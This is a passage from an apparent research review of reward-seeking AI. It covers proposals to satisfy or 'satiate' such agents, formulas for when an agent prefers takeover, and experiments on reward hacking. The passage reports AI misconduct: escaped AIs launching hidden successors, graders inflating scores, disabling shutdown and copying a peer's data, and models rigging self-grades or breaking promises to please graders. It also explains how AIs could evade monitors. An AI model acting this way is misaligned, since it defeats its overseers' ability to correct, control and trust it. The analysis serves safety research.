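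An AI may still doubt that the answers are correct or that the grader will accept the key. One participant suggested that the task instructions include a checksum of the grading code, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. An escaped AI could then read the code outside, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and see that the key earned full reward. Another participant proposed publishing a fingerprint of the correct answer. The post's author noted that on a multiple-choice question, an AI could find the answer by computing the fingerprint of each option, unless the fingerprint also covered a random number. An AI that distrusted its instructions would also have no reason to trust a fingerprint included in them.

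The AI might also take the answers without signing in, or sign in under a false name. The author thought that developers could make breaking into the guestbook much harder than answering its questions, and that current models wouldn't bother to lie. A critic replied that stealing the answers would leave the security hole open for later instances of the same AI. That gives an AI that cares about those instances a good reason to steal, but a strictly short-run reward-seeker would choose whichever method was more likely to earn its present score.

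The same critic pointed out that many tasks have a score but no answer key. An AI playing a video game might gather advice on strategy from all over the internet, or decide that it would play better with far more computing power. A signed key could cover this case if the grader awarded the highest possible score for it. But if the game had no highest score, a key couldn't guarantee that further effort was pointless. The author accepted that the proposal wouldn't cover every kind of reward hacking.

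Another commenter linked to Martin and colleagues and described the proposal as a boxed suicidal agent. The commenter argued that a capable AI, once outside the box, would have little reason not to start a hidden successor to make sure that its answer was right and earned the reward. Even a strict short-run reward-seeker could do this, since graders usually score an answer after the AI has submitted it. If the AI is 95 per cent sure that the grader will accept its key, a successor could add up to five percentage points to its chance of success. An immediate, final score would remove most of this incentive, but as with BoMAI's memory cell, the AI has to believe that the score is final.

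### What could lengthen an agent's horizon

A short-run reward-seeker becomes more dangerous as its episodes get longer. Take the earlier example in which a hacked channel pays 1 per step and the developers shut the agent down with probability q at each step, but suppose now that the agent cares only about the n steps left in its episode. An immediate takeover is better than quiet hacking if its chance of success is greater than

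(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/(nq)

With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the agent needs to be about 96 per cent sure of winning before it will fight with 10 steps left, 63 per cent sure with 100 left and only 10 per cent sure with 1,000 left. At 1,000 steps, it is nearly as willing to fight as the long-run agent with a discount factor of 0.999.

Long tasks don't always create this incentive. If a model gets a single score when it submits its answer, it can hack the answer and submit at once, so it has no reward left to protect. Work that it cannot finish early, such as running a business for a year, is more dangerous. Redwood Research warns that an AI might also treat its whole deployment as one episode, which could leave enough time for a takeover to increase its reward.

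Models can already do long tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. That estimate counts cheating as failure. Counting it as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considered neither figure robust, and neither measures how far ahead the model cares about reward, but they suggest that long tasks give a model many opportunities to cheat.

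Training on longer tasks could also change what an AI cares about. In an online discussion of reward design, one researcher argued that training scores only what happens within some limited time, so an AI should seek power only if power would raise its score within that time. Another replied that an AI able to make long plans might care about results much further in the future than any in its training, much as a ten-year-old can pursue a thirty-year career plan. A third participant expected the scored period to grow to a year or even ten, because much valuable work relies on long memory. The first researcher's argument is more convincing for models trained on separate, short tasks, and it will get weaker as developers train models on longer projects. The answers proposal includes a similar prediction, that laboratories will teach models to care about getting both the current answer and the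 next one right, because that is a useful ability.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could develop goals that extend beyond the episode. The model might acquire a long-run goal for unrelated reasons and then realise that high reward would help it reach that goal. Or training might give the model such a goal because having it motivates the model to get high reward.

Developers could try to shorten the AI's time horizon instead. One method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each action partly according to an overseer's judgement of its long-term merits, so that the AI has less reason to pursue later outcomes itself. Redwood Research thinks this could help produce an agent that cares only about the reward credited to its current action, and such an agent could hardly take over the world with one action. However, the agent might still cooperate with itself across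 actions. Once it controlled the reward, it could reward the actions that had helped while giving up little, and Redwood Research is not very reassured by the obstacles to such cooperation. Critics of MONA also doubt that it can produce AIs capable enough to compete with those trained on outcomes.

Even if training produces a short-run motive, it may not last. The argument from Gandhi's pill doesn't apply, because an agent that cares only about the present episode has no objection to a change that takes effect afterwards. Redwood Research expects that if an AI has even a slight long-run goal alongside its short-run ones, it may settle on the long-run goal when it reflects on what it wants. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that an unusually ambitious task could lead one instance of a model to adopt a long-run goal. That instance might pass the goal on to others through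 a shared memory or by running copies of the model without permission, so the change might need to happen only once.

An AI might also look beyond its current task if it cared about other copies of itself. Redwood Research expects that, by default, one reward-seeking instance will report another's misbehaviour if reporting earns it reward. But an AI that also wanted later copies to be rewarded would have a reason to keep a hack secret, so that the hack still worked long after its own task was finished.

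Some evidence suggests that models favour other models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings for signs that they took one another's welfare into account. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for instances of their own model family than for other models. *AI, 동료 살리려 거짓말·점수 조작…버클리 실험서 드러나* (최, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, describes experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, in which models graded other models that faced deletion if they scored too low. Some graders gave high marks to wrong answers, and some disabled the shutdown procedure or moved the other model's data to another server.

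Neither experiment shows that a model wants its copies to receive reward. The Berkeley researchers described a pattern of behaviour without claiming that any model had feelings or motives of its own. Cassel and colleagues also found that Opus 4.8 showed more regard when it had to give up less to help. A model like that might protect a hack for its successors when it lost nothing by doing so, but sign the guestbook when its own score depended on it.

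## Agents whose wish for reward can be satisfied

The valve might also work on an agent that cares about the future, if it wants little and expects to keep getting it. Redwood Research compares this kind of AI to a hungry person. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if there were no other way to eat, but hunger does little harm where people can easily get food. Similarly, an AI's wish for reward might be harmless if its developers could easily supply nearly all the reward it wants.

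### Why a cap on reward is not enough

An obvious way to make an AI easy to satisfy is to limit the reward it can get. A forum contributor worked through the simplest case, a superintelligence that cares only about whether its reward is 0 or 1. The limit has to be part of how the agent makes decisions, because an agent that wants more reward could rewrite a reward function that allows only those two values. The contributor therefore imagined an agent that treats every reward other than 0 or 1 as 0.

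This agent has no use for an astronomically large reward, but it still cares about how likely it is to get the 1. It will take over whenever

P(reward = 1 | takeover) > P(reward = 1 | no takeover)

If the agent is 97 per cent sure of getting its reward by cooperating and 98 per cent sure of getting it by seizing the channel, it will seize the channel.

Developers can try to make takeover riskier for the AI or cooperation safer for it, but these aims can conflict. The contributor suggested rolling a die whenever a monitor reports a takeover, and punishing the AI only on a six, so that an innocent AI has less to fear from false alarms. If the monitor wrongly accuses an innocent AI 3 per cent of the time and catches a guilty one 90 per cent of the time, the die raises an innocent AI's chance of keeping its reward from 97 to 99.5 per cent, but it also raises a guilty AI's chance from 10 to 85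 per cent. The contributor concluded that the scheme would probably fail against a superintelligence, which might take over within milliseconds or fool any automatic monitor.

A cap does help with a different problem, which is that a language model's answers can get worse while their scores rise if it is steered too hard towards answers that an imperfect scoring model rates highly. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a tight cap on the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) prevented this. But the language model was exploiting errors in the scores, and had no opportunity to seize the system that produced them.

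### Preferences that level off

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes putting the limit into the AI's own preferences. Forethought, a research organisation, wants developers to train AIs to value each extra dollar of resources less than the one before. Its preferred formula for the value of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α measures how strongly the AI avoids risk. However large w becomes, u never exceeds 1, so a modest sum can be worth almost as much to the AI as the whole universe.

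Forethought's example sets α at 0.01 and gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of a successful rebellion. The AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promise. An offer of x dollars will secure its cooperation if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. If the AI's trust rose to 90 per cent, about $81 would be enough. If its trust fell below 50 per cent, no sum would be enough, because even unlimited wealth has a value of only 1. By contrast, an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely.

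Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because an AI with a much higher α might prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of a $394 payment. Forethought's proposal concerns resources, but the same reasoning applies to reward. An AI with limited wants still compares its chances, and it cooperates because it might lose something it already expects to get if it rebels.

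### An experiment with needs and a reset button

These arguments assume an agent that weighs its options correctly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when an agent trained with an ordinary learning algorithm can satisfy itself at the press of a button. In the main task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It also had internal needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent earned reward by relieving them.

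The total strength of the needs, D, was the sum of their squares. The reward for each step was D before the step minus D after it. Over an episode, these rewards add up to D at the start minus D at the end, because the values in between cancel. Since D started at 0.75 and could not fall below zero, no behaviour could earn more than 0.75 from relieving needs. Reaching the goal earned a separate reward of up to 1.

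Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they learned in all 20 runs without it and in none of the 20 with it. The agents with the reset action kept their needs low but otherwise behaved almost at random.

This failure came from the learning process rather than from the reward. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and still reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. Metoyer suspects that random presses already supplied most of the available satisfaction, which made the rare reward for reaching the goal hard to learn from, but did not test this.

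A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored work on the main task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. This supports the worry from the 2022 thread that an attractive hack could keep a weak AI from ever becoming useful. It also suggests that designers could partly remedy the problem by adding a small penalty for using the hack. The experiment did not test whether an agent would defend its source of satisfaction, because nothing in the grid threatened the reset action.

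### Paying the AI

Under the satiation proposal that Redwood Research published in March 2026, developers keep paying an AI only as long as they do not catch it undermining human control. They find a suitable payment by experiment:

1. Choose a task like those the AI will do in deployment.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for an AI that gets caught, such as no payment or an average reward.
3. Choose how close to full satisfaction the payment should come, for example 99 per cent.
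4. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If it loses the gamble, it gets the neutral outcome.
5. Adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two offers, then repeat the experiment with other tasks.

During deployment, the AI receives the guaranteed payment as long as it appears to cooperate. The experiments have to be honest, so the developers must pay whatever the AI chooses in them. If no guaranteed payment is attractive enough, they can pay by lottery. An AI that cooperates then receives the maximum payment with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × its task score, and an AI that gets caught has no chance of receiving it.

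Developers might satisfy an AI that wants reward by giving it a reward of 1 and using that reward to calculate a training update. They need not apply the update to the model they deploy, as long as the AI doesn't care whether they do. Redwood Research estimates that calculating updates for every output would add about 70 per cent to the cost of running the model. Developers would have to give up much more to satisfy an AI that wants influence over the deployed model, since they would have to let its wishes shape the system doing their most important work.

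The condition for cooperation follows from the choice in step 4. Let the AI's favourite cheap outcome be worth 1 and the neutral outcome 0, so that the guaranteed payment is worth 0.99. If the AI believes with probability c that the developers will keep their word, cooperation is worth 0.99c. A takeover that succeeds with probability p, and otherwise leaves the AI with the neutral outcome, is worth p. The AI therefore cooperates as long as

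p < 0.99c

An AI that is 95 per cent sure of getting the easily provided reward it most wants would need to be more than about 94 per cent sure of winning before it rebelled. This assumes that winning would bring the AI nothing it values more than that reward. If winning could bring something worth 100 times as much to it, a 1 per cent chance of success would be enough to tempt it.

The procedure has been tested only informally. Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 charitable donation, with a further $5 for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of something else it wanted. The task was to explain the importance of the Stamp Act to the American Revolution. In one conversation the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in another it declined both options and denied having hidden wants of this kind. A model that denies such wants might not have them, or might expect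 its developers to disapprove of them.

Offering a model a reward can change its behaviour only if the behaviour depends on what the model stands to gain. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* offers some evidence that it does. In its experiments, frontier models cheated less when they had a workable alternative and more as that alternative became less favourable. Smaller models often took the alternative even when it left them no better off than losing. This suggests that the more capable models were weighing what they stood to gain or lose, though it doesn't establish that anyone could satisfy them.

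A satisfied AI might also stop trying. It might give up after its code fails the tests several times, because it has little reward left to gain. Some reviewers of the satiation proposal saw no reason to expect a loss of effort, while others thought it would almost certainly ruin the plan. Developers could train the AI to work hard despite the guaranteed reward, but this might teach it to care intensely about the small remaining bonus. The guaranteed reward might then no longer keep it from cheating, even if it had once seemed fifty times more important than anything the AI could gain that way.

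### A reliable promise and the takeover threshold

If an AI wants its reward to continue, a promise of continued reward can raise the takeover threshold from the earlier example by lowering q, here the AI's estimate of the chance at each step that its reward stops for good. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, cutting q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the threshold from about 0.09 to about 0.91. An AI that would have attempted a takeover with a one-in-ten chance of success would then need a chance better than nine in ten. If the developers give a reward of 0.99 at each step while a successful takeover would bring 1, the threshold falls slightly, to 0.90.

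More patient agents need more reliable promises. To keep the threshold at 0.9 or higher, q must be no more than about a ninth of 1 − γ. That is roughly 0.0001 when γ is 0.999, and 0.00001 when γ is 0.9999. If a step is a day, a q of 0.0001 means the reward lasts about 27 years on average. Developers who plan to replace a model within a year can't honestly promise to keep it running that long. They might be able to promise continued reward for a stored copy, but only some AIs would want that.

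False alarms can also lower the threshold. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags the AI once in every thousand steps, and the developers permanently end the arrangement whenever the monitor flags it. Then q cannot fall below 0.001, and the threshold cannot rise above about 0.5 for an agent with a γ of 0.999. If the AI lost only one step's reward for each false alarm, the threshold would hardly change. Developers therefore have a good reason to withhold single rewards for doubtful behaviour and save permanent penalties for clear cases.

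### The spillway motivation

Developers could train an AI to have wants that are easy to satisfy, instead of looking for ones it already has. A commenter on the satiation proposal wondered why such a want should concern reward at all, and suggested an AI that wanted a tungsten cube to stay on the desk of Anthropic's chief executive and valued each further year 21 per cent less than the one before. Half of the total value would then come from the first three years. If the AI saw a 1 per cent risk each year of losing the cube for good, its takeover threshold would be about 96 per cent.

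In April 2026, Redwood Research proposed giving a model a "spillway motivation", a wish to score well on the current task, before reinforcement learning begins. The new motive would absorb the effects of faulty rewards, as a dam's spillway safely carries away excess water. Redwood chose a wish for reward because reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever motive leads a model to hack. When a model cheated on a programming test, training would strengthen this fairly harmless wish instead of a desire for power. A wish for something unrelated, such as a cube, would not explain the cheating, so training could still create a more dangerous motive alongside it.

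Developers must be able to satisfy the model's wish for reward with few resources, the model must believe what they tell it about its score, and the wish must not change during deployment. Ideally, the wish would also extend only to the current task, making the model a short-run reward-seeker as well as a satisfiable one.

The model wants the score that the developers' scoring function would give its work, not a number stored in a computer. Redwood Research compares this to a student who wants to have earned a good grade and would still be proud of the work if the teacher wrote down the wrong mark. Overwriting a stored score would not satisfy such a model, so a valve that allowed only this would fail. During deployment, the developers would instead set the scoring function to return the maximum and tell the model they had done so. The model's other motives, which they hope would include a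 real wish to help, would then guide its work.

The proposed message to the deployed model promises a high score as long as the model makes a faithful attempt at its tasks. It also says that the scoring function, which the model may read, always gives the maximum. A suspicious model could notice that these statements don't quite match. A guaranteed maximum gives the model no reason to behave well, but if the score depends on a faithful attempt, the model has a reason to look well behaved.

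Redwood Research also worries that the wish for a high score might displace the model's better motives during training, since that wish alone would be enough to earn full reward. The model might also come to use its new skills only when a score was at stake. Satisfying the wish would then leave the model harmless but less useful.

### First results

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reported the first tests in May 2026. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 with a spillway motivation. They then gave it 200 examples of PRISM-4 deciding to cheat when it had not been promised a score. After that, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The model could still earn full reward by writing the expected answers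 directly into its program.

During this training, the researchers told the model that its wish for a score was unsatisfied. They then told it that the wish was satisfied and tested it on ten new problems, and it cheated about 10 per cent of the time. When they left out the 200 examples, it cheated about 100 per cent of the time.

They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable, or ask it to cheat, so that it won't learn to cheat unasked. The best general instruction left cheating at about 50 per cent in later tests, while an instruction that named the exact trick reduced it to about zero. The comparison is uneven because the models in the inoculation tests did not get the extra training on documents and examples.

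The fall to 10 per cent may have little to do with satisfaction, because the model could have learned to cheat with one prompt wording and not with another. Commenters suggested checking this by training and testing the model with two prompts unrelated to PRISM-4, or by changing only a few words between the two prompts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that models can learn to cheat in this way. Two small models trained with an extra sentence in their prompts cheated almost every time, but nearly stopped when the sentence was removed. The sentence told them only that the test would pass if they made no errors, and did not mention satisfying a wish.

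In the spillway experiment, the model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests when its wish was supposedly unsatisfied. An honest solution would have earned full marks, so a model that wanted a high score would have had no need to cheat. The researchers accept that the model had not properly learned the intended motive, and attribute this to the 200 examples, all of which showed cheating. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that developers can create a satisfiable wish for reward, and it did not test whether such a wish would restrain an AI capable of takeover.

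### How payment differs from an open valve

An AI that uses an open valve takes its reward without permission and has to expect that someone may close the valve, so leaving it open does little to lower q. Under satiation, developers reward the AI for apparent cooperation and promise that more reward will follow. Developers who left a valve open could get part of this benefit by promising never to close it, but the AI would still lose nothing by misbehaving unless they could also cut off its reward.

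Satiation and the spillway are also meant to let the AI keep working without a reason to cheat. Neither requires developers to give the AI access to its reward channel or let it practice breaking in.

Payment can also influence some agents that would ignore a valve. An AI with no interest in reward might accept money, a charitable donation or a promise to preserve its weights (the numbers that define the trained model). The spillway proposal tries to create an interest in reward before training produces a worse motive. Both approaches therefore partly answer premise 2, but they require more of developers than the valve does. Developers must know what the AI wants, and the AI must believe them.

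### When the AI will not settle

Getting the AI to believe the promise may be the hardest part. Developers control much of what an AI sees and can train beliefs into it, so Redwood Research thinks it would be reasonable for the AI to doubt even its memory of past payments. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that reacted to almost any mention of reward by speculating at length about what the developers wanted it to think, and what they wanted it to think they wanted. An AI that reasons like this could interpret a sincere promise as another test. If its trust in the promise fell to 60 per cent, it would rebel whenever it thought its chance of success was above about 59 per cent.

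An overconfident AI might rebel even when its real chances were poor. Experiments used to decide how much reward to give the AI might not reveal this, because in them the AI is offered a lottery with stated odds. In a real takeover attempt, it would have to judge its own abilities, and current models often attempt tasks that are too hard for them.

The basic limit on satiation is that it would probably fail with a vastly more powerful AI. Redwood Research expects such an AI to consider people unpredictable, especially while the balance of power is changing quickly, and to take by force what they would have given it. Forethought accepts this limit but argues that deals with earlier, weaker AIs could still be valuable, because those AIs could reveal their misaligned goals and help with safety research before stronger ones arrive.

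If developers can easily satisfy an AI's wish for reward, anyone else can too. A hostile group, or another AI with greater ambitions, could promise it reward in return for help. The offer might be convincing if whoever made it seemed likely to win, since keeping the promise would then take almost none of the winner's resources. Redwood Research considers it possible that an AI could be influenced without receiving any message, if it expected whoever eventually took power to reward past helpers. Developers have an advantage if they provide reward first and reliably, but they would lose much of that advantage if the AI expected them to lose control.

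### Mixed motives

The outcome of these proposals depends most on what else the AI wants. Redwood Research compares two AIs that are each 90 per cent reward-seeking. The other 10 per cent is a wish to be helpful, harmless and honest in the first AI, and a wish for long-term power in the second. If each AI's reward is guaranteed whatever it does, the 90 per cent no longer affects its choices. The first AI will then act almost as if it were entirely helpful, and the second almost as if it wanted only power.

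Withholding payment from an AI that gets caught restrains the second one somewhat. Suppose a piece of sabotage would fully satisfy its wish for power if it went unnoticed, and would cost it all its reward if the developers caught it. If d is the chance of getting caught, the AI will go ahead when

0.1 × (1 − d) > 0.9 × d

which means when d is below 10 per cent. An AI that wanted only power, and had nothing to lose, would go ahead at any d below 100 per cent. The reward-seeking part therefore still helps where monitoring is good. Where people can't easily check the work, as in much safety research, d may be well below 10 per cent.

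Before satiation, the second AI might have spent most of its effort on getting a high score, and developers might have noticed the cheating. Afterwards, it could behave perfectly in every test they could check and sabotage only work they couldn't check. Developers would need good evidence about the remaining 10 per cent before they started satiating the AI. A fall in reward hacking would not provide that evidence, because satiation could cause the same fall in both AIs.

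## Which kind of agent current training produces

The number of dangerous AIs a valve would stop depends on how often training produces agents that want reward and how far into the future they want it. In 2026 researchers began to measure how strongly models pursue reward, but they have much less evidence about how far into the future models want it.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

As long as the reward matches the developers' wishes, a model that aims for the reward behaves just like one that aims for what its developers want. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which kind it is. Højmark and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader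 without writing them down, and it can also write about the grader without acting on what it wrote.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A grader is whatever judges the model's work, including a scoring program in training and a monitor after release. They did not put the new beliefs in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. One model sided with users because it thought graders would reward this.

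Instead, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks with opposite content. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the grader and the users have swapped preferences. Both copies then write code. If f is the use of list comprehensions, the measure is

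grader gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f and users want the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite and users want f)

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed users, and about zero for one with fixed habits. Having the grader and users prefer different things rules out two other explanations. If the documents covered only the grader, a model might write more list comprehensions because it had just read a lot about them, or because it inferred that users liked them too.

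Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving the model's capabilities. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, and the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little, so training had made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

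Another version of the experiment tests honesty, because a preference for one kind of loop is harmless. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

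| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The figure of 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewarded completion changed little, as if the model already expected this. In the other condition, where the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished at all costs. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

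To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to flatter. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to hack their rewards. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had a mean gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. The gaps of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that the model had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

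These results mean that premise 2 covers fewer agents. It is about agents with no interest in reward, and the late o3 checkpoint is hard to describe that way.

### What a large gap leaves open

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and developers normally train a model further before releasing it, which can have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits, and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker may also do well on alignment benchmarks, because it optimises for the grader's judgement. Better scores could mean that the model has better motives or that it has learned what alignment graders reward.

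The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released to the public, still had a gap of 33 points, though only on a question of coding style. This is some evidence that safety training leaves part of the tendency in place.

The tendency may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter version wrote that it might be in a test. The two findings are compatible, because a model can detect that it is being evaluated without aiming for what the evaluator rewards. Olmo may have had less of the kind of training that changed o3. One replication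 can't settle whether o3 or Olmo is more typical.

How much a model seeks reward can also vary between situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. In tests designed to bring out such reasoning, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. These figures measure different things, but none suggests that a model thinks about reward all the time. The dilemma, however, defines the probabilities a, b and c as if each agent were one fixed type. A model that sought reward only in graded programming tasks would ignore a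 valve in its other work, and could do harm there for other reasons.

A large gap also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else. A valve would not stop a model of the second kind, such as the paperclip-seeking AI described earlier.

Even a model that values reward for its own sake might not want what a valve offers. In a discussion of the forum post *Physics of RL*, its author listed several ways a model might think about reward: what the grader wants, what will update the model's weights, or what number is in a particular memory location. A model with any of these concerns could write list comprehensions to please a grader. But only a model concerned with the number in memory, or with weight updates when training uses that number, would have a clear reason to overwrite it. The experiments therefore establish that o3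 came to follow its grader's judgement, but not that it would take control of its reward channel.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The rise in o3's gap fits a general account of how training spreads traits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology, from a description of reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation is

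Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is how common a trait is, w is the reward for each attempt at a task, w̄ is the average reward, and Cov(w, z) measures how much reward and the trait vary together. The trait spreads if attempts that have it get more reward on average than attempts that lack it, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, so the average is 64 per cent. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its success rate divided by the average, the share that reasons about the grader rises to 25 per cent after one round and passes half after five. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched the changes in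 language models they trained.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

One such pressure may come from task variety. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and an invented example shows why it might. Suppose developers can run 10,000 rounds of training. If they use them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets 10,000 rounds of reinforcement. If they spread them over 100 tasks, each task's own trick gets 100. But working out what the grader will accept is a general skill, so some of what the model learns about it on one task helps on the others. If a tenth of that learning carries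 over, the general skill gets the equivalent of 1,090 rounds on each task (100 from the task itself and 990 from the other 99), about eleven times as much as the local trick.

The post explores the idea in a simplified mathematical model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and the simulated AI can get better at both approaches. In simulations, reward-seeking was more likely to become the dominant approach when the tasks were more varied. More variety could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the relationship between that probability and the variety required was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

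This result depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward gives the model some advantage on average, and that skill at it carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. One commenter objected that reward-seeking might add nothing to the skills each task already needs, in which case a model would do better to improve those skills directly. Another thought that task-specific motives might make the best strategies for a task easier to find. The author also accepted that several assumptions behind the result were unrealistic, including that a model that reasons about reward gets no help from learning to do the task directly.

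When reward-seeking has no advantage, a model's initial motives matter more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies whichever of two equally rewarded motives the model already had more of. Developers might therefore keep a model from becoming a reward-seeker by giving it other motives before reinforcement learning and by fixing faults in their graders. They could also use the effects of initial motives and grader faults to produce a reward-seeker for which a valve would work.

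The argument from variety neither supports nor undermines premise 4, because it applies to any strategy that helps on many tasks. *Physics of RL* gives the pursuit of power as another example. More varied training may therefore produce fewer agents with no interest in reward, but the argument doesn't establish how many of the others want reward over the long run.

### What models do when the hack is open

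Several experiments gave models an easy hack during training. In an early one, in 2024, Anthropic tested whether models that learned milder ways of gaming their training might go on to tamper with their reward. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that a model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven. Those models are now far out of date, so the low rate is only of historical interest.

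Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one version of the training, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward, so it fully controlled its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. In a third, it received the outside reward and did not grade itself.

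When Llama's own grades were its reward on the summarising task, its reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With outside rewards, both were about 0.20. The gap between average grade and average accuracy was about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward, and about 0.55 when they didn't. Much of the overrating therefore came from ordinary overconfidence, but controlling the reward made it considerably worse. The effect was smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, probably because a right answer is easier to recognise there.

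Llama mostly stopped doing its tasks properly, much as the 2019 proposal predicted for an AI with an easy hack. Africa and Ting's algorithm compares each reward with an average, so training had almost no further effect once nearly every grade was close to the maximum. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward, but Mistral more likely kept a skill it already had, because correct answers earned no reward in this version of the training.

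The experiment is good evidence that training with an open channel produces models that use it. It doesn't establish that they want reward, because the algorithm would reinforce behaviour that earned high grades even in a model that had no representation of where its reward came from. Africa and Ting also prove that an ideal reward-maximiser would choose the hack. If the hack gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most r < 1, hacking is better by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. Their proof assumes that the hack is always available, so the agent never has to defend it. This was also true in the experiment, where nobody tried to take away the models' power to grade themselves.

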